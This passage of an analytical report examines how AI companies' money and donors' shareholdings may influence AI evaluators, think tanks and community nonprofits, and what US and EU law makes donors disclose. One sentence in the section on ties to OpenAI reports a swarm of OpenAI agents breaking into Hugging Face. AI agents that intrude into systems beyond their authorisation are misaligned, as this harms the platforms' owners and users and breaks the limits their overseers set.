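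Some of METR's acknowledged supporters have more direct links to Anthropic than the one through RAND. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, another METR supporter, took part in the same round. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that GIC (2026) lists among the significant investors in Anthropic's May 2026 round. Gifts from these individuals are not gifts from the firm, and Tallinn and Schmidt may have since sold their shares.

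Personal ties are easier to document. Karnofsky was once an unpaid adviser to METR, and METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside.

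### How large the shareholding is

Bass puts the Anthropic stock held by Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, at $500 million early in 2025 and $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Bass is a critic, but the two figures are consistent with each other. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, so both amounts come to about 0.8% of the company. If the foundation still held that share in November, its stock was worth roughly $12 billion at the offering price.

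Bass also says that the stock makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. According to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, the foundation had $7.94 billion in total assets in 2024. If that already included $500 million of Anthropic stock and nothing else in the portfolio changed, the foundation would have had about $15.1 billion by mid-2026, 51% of it in Anthropic stock. At the offering price, the stock would make up about 62%. Bass may well be right, although the foundation's other investments and grants will have changed the total.

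These figures don't support his further claim that METR's funders might collapse if Anthropic did. On the same assumptions, the foundation would still have about $7.4 billion without the shares, roughly 900 times METR's 2025 budget. It would have less to give, and small grantees might suffer first, but it could still afford to fund METR.

### Whether the tie gives an incentive

A donor with billions in Anthropic stock has a reason to want Anthropic to do well. The donor's grantees share that reason only if they expect to lose a grant over an unfavourable report about the company, which they may fear even if nobody threatens them. Moving the shares from Moskovitz to a charity stops him from profiting when their price rises, but the charity still gains more money to give away.

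Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* does little to settle the worry. It requires staff who investigate grants to disclose close relationships and financial interests that might conflict with their work, and it bars staff from trading in companies on a restricted list. The published summary does not mention the main donors' shareholdings, so a grant officer with a modest investment in an AI company would face closer checks than the donors.

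Berger denies that Coefficient serves one company. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith, adding that Coefficient doesn't have the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI as others do. The people making the grants may see it that way, but the shares would lose value if Anthropic did badly, whether or not anyone at Coefficient cared about the rivalry.

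Another problem with Bass's account is that no METR finding could count against it. He argues that warnings about AI help Anthropic by generating hype and support for regulation, and that reassuring evaluations would help it too, so METR would be serving Anthropic whatever it found. To be testable, the theory would have to make a specific prediction, such as that METR will judge Anthropic's models more leniently than competitors' equally risky models.

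Joe Bak-Coleman, the lead author of the study of company ties in social media research, makes a more careful case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He maps the funding and staff of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research groups that includes METR. He finds that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He objects to this structure but doesn't accuse individuals of bad faith. He uses METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

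*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the forum's 19-page independence standard. The standard's checklist covers whether evaluators "simultaneously work for" the company they assess or its direct competitors, but not jobs they have just left or are trying to get. During an assessment of Anthropic before its stock market listing, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist answer about simultaneous work was still no. METR publicly disclosed the talks, but the standard didn't require anyone to treat them as a conflict. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

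The prospect of a job at Anthropic is a more direct incentive than a donor's shareholding, because the evaluator would personally receive the salary. The need to keep access is also more direct than a shareholding. Gyges points out that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them from the building, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

Tarbell's position is similar to METR's in some ways. It refuses contributions from companies that develop leading AI systems, and its current policy is not to take personal donations from their employees. Transformer, which Tarbell publishes, discloses to its readers that Coefficient is its primary funder. The tie to a donor with Anthropic shares is therefore closer than METR's. But Tarbell doesn't need Anthropic's permission to publish, and when its reporters write for other outlets, those outlets' editors decide what to print.

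Bass's figures and Bak-Coleman's map cannot show that a shareholding changed an evaluation or an article. For Tarbell, researchers could compare how its reporters and their colleagues at the same outlets cover Anthropic and OpenAI. If only Tarbell's reporters covered Anthropic more favourably than OpenAI, that would be suspicious, though Tarbell might have picked reporters who already favoured Anthropic.

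### Ties to OpenAI and its rivals

Safety groups funded by the OpenAI Foundation are tied much more closely to a company's share price than those funded by Good Ventures. Good Ventures would still have billions without Anthropic, whereas almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. A resilience grantee that found a serious fault in an OpenAI model could reduce the value of its donor's endowment. This is a stronger incentive than the one Bass attributes to METR, but in both cases the incentive isn't evidence that any grantee has changed a finding.

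Individuals also link the two funders. In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's controlling shareholder. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, so one can link METR to the foundation almost as easily as to Anthropic's investors. Berger says that Coefficient and the foundation support overlapping areas, including AI resilience, and that the foundation hired one of his colleagues to lead its work on disease. These links make the two funders more likely to share assumptions about which risks matter, but they provide very little evidence about whom METR would favour.

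Sometimes a reviewer's funders could benefit from criticism of the company under review. When a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach. Redwood's largest known grant came from Coefficient, whose main donors have a stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. A harsh report might have raised the value of their stake. In November OpenAI also named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the forum's standard would require Goodfire to disclose the investment if Anthropic still holds it, but doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

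Epoch AI is the clearest case of a company's money causing problems. OpenAI paid it to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing AI models. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a strong result on the test. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have negotiated harder for transparency. The contract's effect on disclosure is documented, but whether OpenAI's access improved its score is a separate question. Epoch kept back some problems so that it could check.

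Epoch now lists its clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before taking on a project. It also invests part of its own funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio, expecting that this will give it more money when AI matters most. Epoch therefore has a small financial interest in the industry it measures, regardless of who funds it.

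### Findings the funders would not have liked

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of OpenAI's o3 model. The model scored about 10% on FrontierMath, while OpenAI had announced a score of more than 25% the previous December. Epoch suggested several innocent reasons for the gap, including a different model version and more computing power in OpenAI's own test. Epoch still published the lower score, which embarrassed OpenAI, even though the company had paid for FrontierMath.

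METR has criticised Anthropic too. In its review of the research and development section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, among other things, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Similarly, Transformer's article on Anthropic's donors included Elmore's accusation against Coefficient, Transformer's main funder.

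These cases disprove the claim that such groups can't publish anything their funders or the companies would dislike, but they are much weaker evidence that funding has no effect. Nobody outside METR knows what it considered publishing and left out, beyond the general description in its own risk report. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would still need to criticise it occasionally to be credible. METR criticised the quality of an argument, which is less damaging to a company than a finding that it should hold back a profitable model.

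A fairer test would compare evaluators with different funding on the same evidence. Anthropic already works with METR, which is funded by donations, and Accenture, which Anthropic pays. Researchers could ask both to rate a model's risk from the same file, first with the company's name removed and then with it included. Critics would have evidence that METR favours Anthropic if including the name lowered METR's risk ratings for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's, and had no such effect on evaluators without donors who hold Anthropic shares. They would still have to show that the shares were the reason, rather than friendships, job prospects or the need for access.

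## AI company money in think tanks and civil society

Think tanks and community groups can criticise an AI company without its permission, unlike many evaluators that need access to its unreleased models, but they still depend on donors. The best-known dispute over whether a critic lost his job because of a technology company's donations took place in 2017, before the current wave of AI giving.

### Google and New America

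New America is a Washington think tank that began in 1999 with Eric Schmidt, later the head of Google, on its founding board. By 2017 Google and Schmidt's family foundation had given it $21 million, according to The Intercept (2017). One of its programmes, Open Markets, studied monopolies and had become a prominent critic of Google and Amazon.

In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for breaking competition law, and Barry Lynn, who led Open Markets, published a 150-word statement praising the fine. Schmidt complained to New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter. The statement disappeared from the think tank's website for a few hours. A couple of days later Slaughter told Lynn that his team would have to leave. She gave him two months to turn it into a separate organisation, but dismissed him at the end of August, when he took the story to The New York Times.

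Sarah Miller, a member of Lynn's team, gave the most damaging account in Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017). She said Slaughter had told Lynn that Schmidt would withdraw his funding from all of New America unless the team left. Her account is third-hand, since she was relaying what Lynn had heard from Slaughter about Schmidt. Google denied making any threat or playing any part in the decision, and said its funding for 2017 hadn't changed. A spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that Schmidt was displeased, according to a copy of the article on MacSurfer. New America (2017) blamed Lynn's refusal to follow its standards of "openness and institutional collegiality". It added that Open Markets had worked there for more than ten years and that the team's views were "not news to Google".

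Slaughter's emails are better evidence than anyone's public statement. In June 2016, when Lynn was about to hold a conference where Senator Elizabeth Warren would speak about monopolies, Slaughter asked him to "THINK how you are imperiling funding for others" and mentioned that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google. *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018) reports that when Slaughter removed him a year later, she accused him of repeatedly failing to warn colleagues about work that would affect their programmes. But one of the main reasons colleagues needed a warning was that the work might anger a donor. Slaughter may have believed she was punishing Lynn's conduct and not his opinions, but the two are hard to separate here.

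The emails do not show that Google asked for anything. A chief executive who expects a donor to be angry can act without being threatened, and New America had reason to worry about money because it had no endowment and was forecasting an $11 million fall in its net assets for 2017. Its corporate donors together had supplied only 12% of its revenue the year before, so a donor can apparently have a strong influence on a think tank's decisions while funding a small part of its budget.

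Some evidence also favours New America. Its board hired a consultant who interviewed nearly 40 people connected with the organisation and found that most of the employees among them trusted its independence and did not think donors had forced Lynn out. But interviews that an employer arranges soon after a dismissal are weak evidence. Franklin Foer, a fellow whose book attacked the large technology companies, told Cohen that a fundraiser had tried to distance New America from the book. New America disputes this and points out that it paid for him to write it.

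Cohen describes an earlier incident that nobody seems to dispute. The head of a battery company phoned Slaughter to discuss funding New America and also complained about a fellow's investigation of the company. Slaughter passed the complaint on to the fellow's editor and later apologised to him.

Lynn's team of Google critics lost its place at New America but kept working as the Open Markets Institute. New America began publishing the amount and purpose of each donation, but chose not to adopt a policy on whether staff should warn donors about work they might not welcome.

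### The People-First AI Fund

The OpenAI Foundation's main programme for community groups is the People-First AI Fund. OpenAI promised the fund's initial $50 million while two attorneys general were reviewing its restructuring, and the foundation has since doubled that amount. Most of the money goes to groups with no particular expertise in AI. The table also lists the much smaller grants that OpenAI, the company, made to policy researchers.

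| Grants | Recipients | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, December 2025 | 208 | $40.5 million | $195,000 |
| People-First AI Fund, later first-year grants | 6 named | $9.5 million | $1.6 million |
| People-First AI Fund, October 2026 | 163 | $50 million | $307,000 |
| OpenAI's policy projects, August 2026 | 14 | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | $71,000, plus credits |

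The Associated Press (2025) noted in December that few of the first 208 recipients of the OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund were dedicated to technology. They had applied with plans to teach people about AI, strengthen civic life or widen economic opportunity. The foundation chose the next six grants on its own directors' recommendations. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, five went to health organisations, including one that helps patients get hospital bills forgiven. The sixth went to the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, which will work with the news company Axios to train local reporters to use AI.

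The OpenAI Foundation's 2026 grant round prioritised local journalism, arts and culture, and community services such as legal aid. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists recipients in 35 states and Washington, D.C., including the Honolulu newsroom Civil Beat and the American Journalism Project, which itself funds local newsrooms. Recipients can use any company's AI tools or none. They may spend the money as they choose, except that organisations that pass money on to others receive restricted grants.

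Applicants had to meet stricter conditions than recipients do. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026), they needed an annual budget of between $500,000 and $10 million and a "genuine interest" in learning about AI or using it. The foundation would not consider programmes housed within larger institutions, such as academic research centres and think tanks. That rule excludes many people who write about AI policy professionally. It makes the fund less likely to sway expert debate, but it also means that the fund supports few people equipped to scrutinise OpenAI.

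### OpenAI's policy grants and other companies' programmes

Think tanks could apply to OpenAI itself. In April 2026 the company published policy proposals, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, and invited outsiders to work on them. More than 400 people and organisations responded. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the 14 winners, who have six months for their projects and will report in 2027.

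The conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute will jointly study AI's effects on jobs. The Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to moderate Democrats, will design benefits that follow workers from job to job. The Tax Foundation will compare ways of taxing an economy that uses more AI. Other organizations will work on warning signs that an AI system is improving itself uncontrollably and on sharing information between countries about biological risks.

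Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its economics fund, which had not named any grantees by late November. Each of the fund's smallest grants will equal the total cash that OpenAI divided among 14 projects. The best-documented AI giving by Google, Microsoft and Meta pays for training or for use of their products, so it offers little evidence about think tanks. Most of the recent cases below involve OpenAI, partly because it publishes its grantees' names and partly because its restructuring and legal fight with Elon Musk drew much attention. These cases are not evidence that OpenAI behaves worse than its competitors.

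All these policy grants are small compared with the industry's political spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in contributions from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections.

### Favourable testimony

In other industries, nonprofits comment on the same draft rules as a company more often after receiving a grant from it. Nobody seems to have documented a People-First recipient or one of the 14 policy groups changing its testimony after receiving OpenAI's money. The closest documented case involves campaign money, and the problem was that some nonprofits did not know who was paying.

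In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a California bill on children and chatbots that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about media, had co-sponsored. The governor vetoed it. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, the two organisations then prepared rival ballot measures, but in January 2026 they dropped them for a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and publicly announced their alliance.

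The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a campaign group, then asked child-safety organisations for support. The San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder and that some supporters had not known this. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which relays the Standard's findings, says that neither the coalition's emails nor its website mentioned OpenAI. One nonprofit leader called the emails "pretty misleading". OpenAI had reportedly pledged $10 million to promote the measure.

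The software company Mysterium VPN also summarises the Standard's investigation on its blog, but describes the messages slightly differently. It says that a flyer attached to the February emails named OpenAI in legally required small print, and that the mention was gone by March. Two of the 14 organisations listed at the launch resigned when they learned of OpenAI's role, and a third first heard about it from the newspaper.

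OpenAI's role was on the public record. A state filing from January, OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), gives the coalition's full name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". But a small charity is unlikely to search campaign records before it signs a letter about children's safety.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI paid the members or changed their opinions. Some may have supported the measure on its merits and still objected to promoting it for a company with a direct interest in it. The harm was to legislators and voters, who could have mistaken a company's campaign for an alliance that children's groups had formed on their own. The episode is good evidence that an AI company has used nonprofits' credibility to promote its own policy, but it is not evidence about the effect of grants.

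Other nonprofits publicly opposed the measure. In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined child-safety organisations in asking OpenAI to withdraw it. They argued that it would limit families' ability to sue and let a company write the rules for its own conduct.

### Silence

Silence is hard to document when a group keeps quiet to protect a grant. There is much better public evidence of the harsher pressure that OpenAI put on its critics in the same months that it was inviting nonprofits to apply for grants.

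Musk had sued OpenAI over its move to become a for-profit company. Between August and October 2025, OpenAI's lawyers used that lawsuit to subpoena documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company. One was the Midas Project, a watchdog with a single employee and an income below $75,000 the year before. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, would happily have told OpenAI that Musk didn't fund him, but *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) reports that the company also asked about every other donor and requested all the group's documents and messages about OpenAI's governance.

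OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit and that the company wanted to know whether its competitors were behind these groups. He had a specific reason to ask about Encode, a policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, because it had filed a brief in the lawsuit supporting some of Musk's arguments. That explains questions about Musk's money, but not OpenAI's request for Encode's communications about SB 53, the California AI safety law that Encode was then helping to pass. In August, the judge who had allowed some of these inquiries said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for.

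The demands caused problems even for groups that handed over little. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, saving it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, according to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Johnston could not buy legal insurance afterwards, and at least one insurer cited the dispute as its reason.

The subpoenas did not silence the recipients. Encode gave OpenAI no documents, and the governor signed SB 53 in September. Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that he had not brought up the subpoena while the bill was being debated because he wanted the debate to stay on the bill's merits. Four months later the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new law when it released a coding model. The company disputes the accusation, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated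 California’s new AI safety law*. A public fight may even have helped these groups by drawing attention to them. But these reports would not show whether other organisations saw what happened and decided to avoid the subject.

More than 60 organisations belong to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition formed to defend the nonprofit's assets during OpenAI's restructuring. One member, the San Francisco Foundation, received a subpoena, while another, the organising network PICO California, received a $450,000 grant. PICO's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) that the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to every charity, and that PICO would stay in the coalition.

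This is the best piece of evidence that the foundation will fund a critic and that a grantee can remain critical. It would be stronger if PICO had publicly opposed the company on something costly after receiving the money. The demand McKellar mentioned was for the foundation to give more, which a grateful recipient could also ask for.

EPIC, Encode and the Midas Project, often cited as evidence that civil society remains independent, show that criticism continues. But none of them appears to be an OpenAI grantee, so they don't show whether taking OpenAI's money makes a group quieter.

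### Adapting to AI or restricting it

These grants may most clearly affect how nonprofits spend their time. A legal aid office that wins a People-First grant might test software that helps tenants fight eviction. An office that wants its city to stop using AI in housing decisions could also apply, since the foundation supports efforts to help communities make "informed decisions" about AI tools. But it would have to present its campaign against the technology as an interest in exploring it, and compete with thousands of groups that want to use it.

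OpenAI's policy grants set the subject more directly. Applicants had to name the OpenAI proposals they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge", according to OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026). A think tank could win by arguing against one of the company's ideas, but it still had to start from them. Nine of the 14 winning projects concern sharing AI's benefits or spreading its use, and five concern resilience. None of the published summaries describes a plan to study whether governments should make AI companies liable for harm, break them up or limit what they may build. With so few grants, this could be chance. If a tenth of the good applications had covered those subjects, a random selection of 14 would still have included none of them 23% of the time.

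The recipients' political variety is some reassurance that OpenAI isn't trying to buy a party line. They include both the American Enterprise Institute and the Progressive Policy Institute, and *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) describes the American winners as coming from across the political spectrum. But left and right can disagree about taxes and welfare while agreeing that AI should spread quickly and that government should cushion the effects, and how AI is handled matters more to OpenAI. A better test of variety would be whether the winners include groups that want to slow the company down.

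In June 2026, two months before the awards, an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute argued in The Atlantic that the panic over data centres was overblown (Progressive Policy Institute, 2026). OpenAI's grant cannot have caused an opinion he had already published. The company may have funded the institute because it liked the institute's outlook, which would be selection, or only because it liked the proposal on benefits.

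OpenAI also funds some research into harm from its products. In November 2026 it gave $2 million to a scientific network that studies AI's effects on children. The researchers keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. Critics had called an earlier $2 million programme on AI's harms "grantwashing", arguing that small grants give researchers a conflict of interest and leave the largest risks unstudied. The right to publish negative findings answers part of that criticism, but the new grant is no larger than the earlier programme.

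Whether AI company money shifts the agenda depends on what other donors do. The biggest rival source is Humanity AI, a joint programme of ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, that plans to give $500 million over five years. In September 2026 it invited applications for $10 million in grants to community groups, including groups that want to "challenge AI that doesn't serve communities" (Humanity AI, 2026). Its director said she wanted to see what a better future looks like "with AI or without it". The programme doesn't favour any company's commercial chatbot, but where a project depends on AI models, it does prefer open ones, which anyone can download and run.

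Humanity AI would spend $100 million a year, twice as much as the People-First AI Fund. Groups that want to resist AI therefore have somewhere else to apply for funding, which weakens the claim that company money is crowding out their work. But the foundation behind the People-First AI Fund planned to give far more overall, $1 billion in 2026 alone, although much of that is for medical research.

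Independent foundations don't always act as a counterweight, either. In October the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation, which had been working with cities on AI since 2023, launched a joint $50 million programme to help cities use it in public services. The work includes good causes, such as flood warnings in Rio de Janeiro, but the partnership also adds an independent foundation's reputation and expertise to the work on adopting AI.

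### Dependence

A grant of $307,000, the 2026 average, would be 61% of the budget of the smallest eligible group and 3% of the largest. A group that lost 61% of its income would probably have to dismiss most of its staff. The real figures are likely to be much lower, because Granted AI, a site that lists grants, describes a ceiling of 10% of the applicant's budget, so a group with a $500,000 budget could receive at most $50,000. New America's experience suggests that even 10% can matter when the rest of the budget is short.

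Unrestricted money gives a donor less control than a project grant does. The donor can't demand a particular report or withhold the next instalment because it dislikes a chapter, but it can still decline to renew. A small charity may also value unrestricted money more than a project grant, because few donors offer it and it pays for rent and salaries that project grants leave out.

Renewals seem rare so far, since the 2026 list includes only a few earlier recipients. That limits long-term dependence. It also leaves many groups still hoping for a grant, because nearly 3,000 applied in the first round and about 7% received one from the open call.

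A rough calculation suggests that current grantees have more reason than new applicants to avoid criticising OpenAI. A new applicant with a 7% chance of $195,000 can expect about $14,000, so if it believes that criticism would halve its chance, speaking out costs it about $7,000. A current grantee that believes the same, and thinks it has an even chance of a second grant of that size, would give up about $49,000. These losses depend on what the groups believe about the foundation, which may not hold criticism against anyone, as PICO's grant suggests. But applicants have no way to check, and by October 2026 nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which critics of the restructuring published.

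Newsrooms are a special case because reporting on powerful companies is part of their job. A local paper with an OpenAI Foundation grant may have to cover a data centre or a state AI bill. Unlike the Tarbell Center, newsrooms with these grants have accepted money from a foundation that controls a leading AI company. No published comparison seems to show that their coverage has changed.

The 14 policy groups probably depend on OpenAI least. An average of $71,000 is tiny for an institution like the American Enterprise Institute, which spends tens of millions of dollars a year. But the money could matter a lot to the one or two researchers whose salaries it pays.

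### Following grantees' statements over time

Researchers could test whether grants lead to silence or favourable testimony by comparing what grantees said before and after receiving them. They would need a comparison group, because the public mood about AI is changing quickly. Applicants who narrowly missed out could serve as one, but, as with university grants, only the donor knows who they are.

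Researchers could instead use the two published lists to compare the 208 groups funded in December 2025 with the roughly 150 groups first funded in October 2026, which made up most of that round. Both sets wanted the money and eventually got it. The comparison is flawed because the priorities changed between rounds, so the later set includes more theatres and newsrooms. The later groups were also applying during the summer of 2026, and if they held back criticism while they waited, the study would understate the effect of a grant.

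The researchers would then collect each group's testimony, open letters, press quotations and posts for at least a year before the first grants. People who didn't know which groups had received money would record whether each statement criticised OpenAI, supported a bill that OpenAI opposed, or discussed restricting AI at all. They should also record statements about Google and Anthropic. Suppose grantees' criticism of OpenAI falls from 10 statements a year to 8, while their criticism of other AI companies rises from 10 to 15. Without the grants, one would have expected criticism of OpenAI to rise to 15 too, so the estimated effect is a reduction of seven statements a year.

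Sample size is again a problem, because groups such as food banks seldom comment on AI companies. If 5% of groups would normally criticise OpenAI in a given year, about ten of the 208 grantees and seven or eight of the others would do so. The standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 2.3 percentage points, so the study could reliably detect grantees falling almost completely silent but would probably miss a halving in the share that criticise OpenAI. Researchers could learn more from groups that speak often, such as newsrooms and advocacy networks like PICO.

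The think tanks need a separate study. There are only 14 projects, but institutes like these publish constantly. Researchers could compare each institute's work on AI liability or competition law before and after August 2026 with the work of similar institutes without a grant. They would also have to ask which papers the institutes planned and then dropped. In the New America case, the public learned about the pressure over unwelcome work only because Lynn refused to leave quietly and the emails came out.

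## What the law makes donors disclose

Leaked emails and lawsuits have exposed a few grants in detail. For the rest, outsiders depend on what the law requires donors and recipients to report, and those requirements vary a lot with the donor's legal form.

Suppose an AI company gives $5 million to a Washington think tank in January 2027. The think tank raises $30 million that year, nearly all of it from donations, and keeps its accounts by the calendar year. By the end of 2028, the public might know which company gave the $5 million, or only that the think tank received a donation of that size.

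### One grant by five routes

If the company pays from its own budget, it reports the gift on its corporate tax return, which is confidential. No general federal rule requires it to publish a list of the charities it supports. Companies that employ lobbyists must report twice a year what they give to organisations that a federal official founded or controls. Those reports would cover a gift to a congressman's charity, but not one to an ordinary think tank.

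The think tank files its own public return, Form 990, with the IRS, the US tax agency. The return includes a list of large donors called Schedule B. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) require a charity with broad public support to list anyone who gave at least $5,000 and more than 2% of its donations, which here means more than about $600,000. The IRS sees the names, but the charity can remove them from the public copy. The amounts stay in, so a reader would learn that somebody gave the think tank $5 million.

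The return is not due until 15 May 2028, and the think tank can extend the deadline to 15 November, 22 months after the gift. The think tank could comment on a draft rule that affects its donor, and more than a year could pass before anyone outside saw the return.

Credits for using an AI model may not appear on Schedule B, which covers gifts of money and property, because free use of a model is probably a service. Anthropic says it keeps its discounts for nonprofits and scientific institutions inside the company because they have commercial as well as public value. A list of its fund's grants would therefore leave them out.

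A private foundation must disclose much more. Its return, Form 990-PF, lists every grant with the recipient, amount and purpose. The return must also name the foundation's own donors, as the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* explains. Readers can use it to trace money from a company through a foundation to a think tank. Anyone can ask the foundation for its last three years of returns, according to the Council on Foundations' *Public Disclosure of Form 990-PF*.

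Private foundations face heavy penalties if they break the 5% payout rule. A foundation with $100 million of investments that paid out nothing would owe a 30% tax on the shortfall, or $1.5 million, for each year it failed to catch up. The IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* describes a further tax of 100% if the foundation still hasn't paid within 90 days of a warning. A foundation can, however, set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects.

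The ban on self-dealing protects a foundation's money by stopping most transactions between the foundation and the company that funds it. The foundation couldn't buy access to the company's AI models for the think tank, for example, or pay off a binding pledge that the company had made. But the ban doesn't limit influence. The tax regulations treat goodwill and public recognition as incidental benefits, and a think tank report that helped the company would not be self-dealing.

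A public charity such as the OpenAI Foundation must also list its larger grants, but it can withhold its donors' names. This hides little in OpenAI's case, because the source of the foundation's wealth is publicly known. But if a company gave through a public charity with a neutral name, the charity's filing could list a grant to a think tank without revealing that the company had paid for it.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, such as Fidelity Charitable, from which a donor recommends grants. The charity's tax return lists the think tank among thousands of recipients but doesn't show whose account the money came from. The think tank usually knows who the donor is, so it can feel as obliged to the company as it would after a direct gift. The company can also take its tax deduction at once and, because the 5% rule doesn't apply, leave the money in the account for years.

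A philanthropic LLC files no public return. If a company owns the LLC outright, tax law normally treats the LLC's spending as the company's own, so the company reports the LLC's grants on the same confidential return as its direct gifts. Anthropic's fund is set up this way. Anthropic must tell investors about anything that matters to the value of their shares, but a $5 million grant is far too small to matter in a company worth more than $1 trillion.

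| Route | What the public can learn | From which document | Latest usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct company grant | Someone gave the think tank $5 million | The think tank's Form 990 | November 2028 |
| Private foundation | The company, the foundation, the think tank and the purpose | The foundation's Form 990-PF | November 2028 |
| Public charity | The charity, the think tank and the purpose, but not necessarily the company | The charity's Form 990 | November 2028 |
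| Donor-advised fund | The charity that holds the account, and the think tank | That charity's Form 990 | May or November 2028, depending on its accounting year |
| Philanthropic LLC | Someone gave the think tank $5 million | The think tank's Form 990 | November 2028 |

A company can also combine these routes. Its private foundation could give the $5 million to a donor-advised fund, and the gift would generally count towards the 5% payout. The foundation's return would then list the charity holding the account, not the think tank.

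Recipients can publish more than the law requires. In a 2025 report, Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, itself a think tank, found that 18 of 50 leading US think tanks revealed little or nothing about their donors, and rated only nine as fully transparent.

### What counts as lobbying

A charity may choose a test that caps its lobbying spending based on its size. A think tank that spends $30 million a year could spend up to $1 million on lobbying, and one that spends $3 million could spend up to $300,000. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity pays a 25% tax on any excess and can lose its tax exemption if it regularly overspends. Charities that don't choose this test face a vaguer one, under which lobbying can't be a substantial part of their work.

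Private foundations are taxed on their own lobbying, but they may give general support to a think tank that lobbies, as long as they don't earmark the money for lobbying.

These limits constrain policy work less than they seem to, because the tax code counts only attempts to influence legislation as lobbying. It doesn't count comments on an agency's draft rule, court briefs, or testimony that a congressional committee has requested in writing. The imagined think tank could spend the whole $5 million on these and remain within its limit.

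### Comments, testimony and papers

Federal agencies generally don't require people who comment on draft rules to say who funds them. In 2013 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration invited commenters on a rule about silica dust to disclose who had paid for the research they submitted. The request was voluntary, but a group of Republican senators objected that it could discourage people from commenting.

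The House of Representatives requires outside witnesses to fill in a form disclosing any federal grants, federal contracts or foreign government payments related to the subject of the hearing. A scholar from the think tank who testified on AI would have to list a small federal research grant but could leave out the company's $5 million. The Senate has no such rule covering all its committees.

The European Union requires more disclosure from organisations that try to influence its institutions. They must generally join its transparency register before meeting senior European Commission officials. Think tanks and other groups that don't represent commercial interests have to name each donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of their annual budget. The $5 million would be 17% of the think tank's income, so the company's name would appear. If the company gave $2.5 million a year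 for two years instead, each payment would be about 9% of a $27.5 million income, and the think tank wouldn't have to name the company.

Academic disclosure usually depends on what authors report about themselves. Many medical journals use a standard form that covers the previous three years. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asks authors to disclose their funding and competing interests, but the anonymous version that reviewers see leaves this out. Reviewers judge a paper without knowing who paid for it, which protects authors from prejudice but prevents reviewers from giving sponsored work extra scrutiny.

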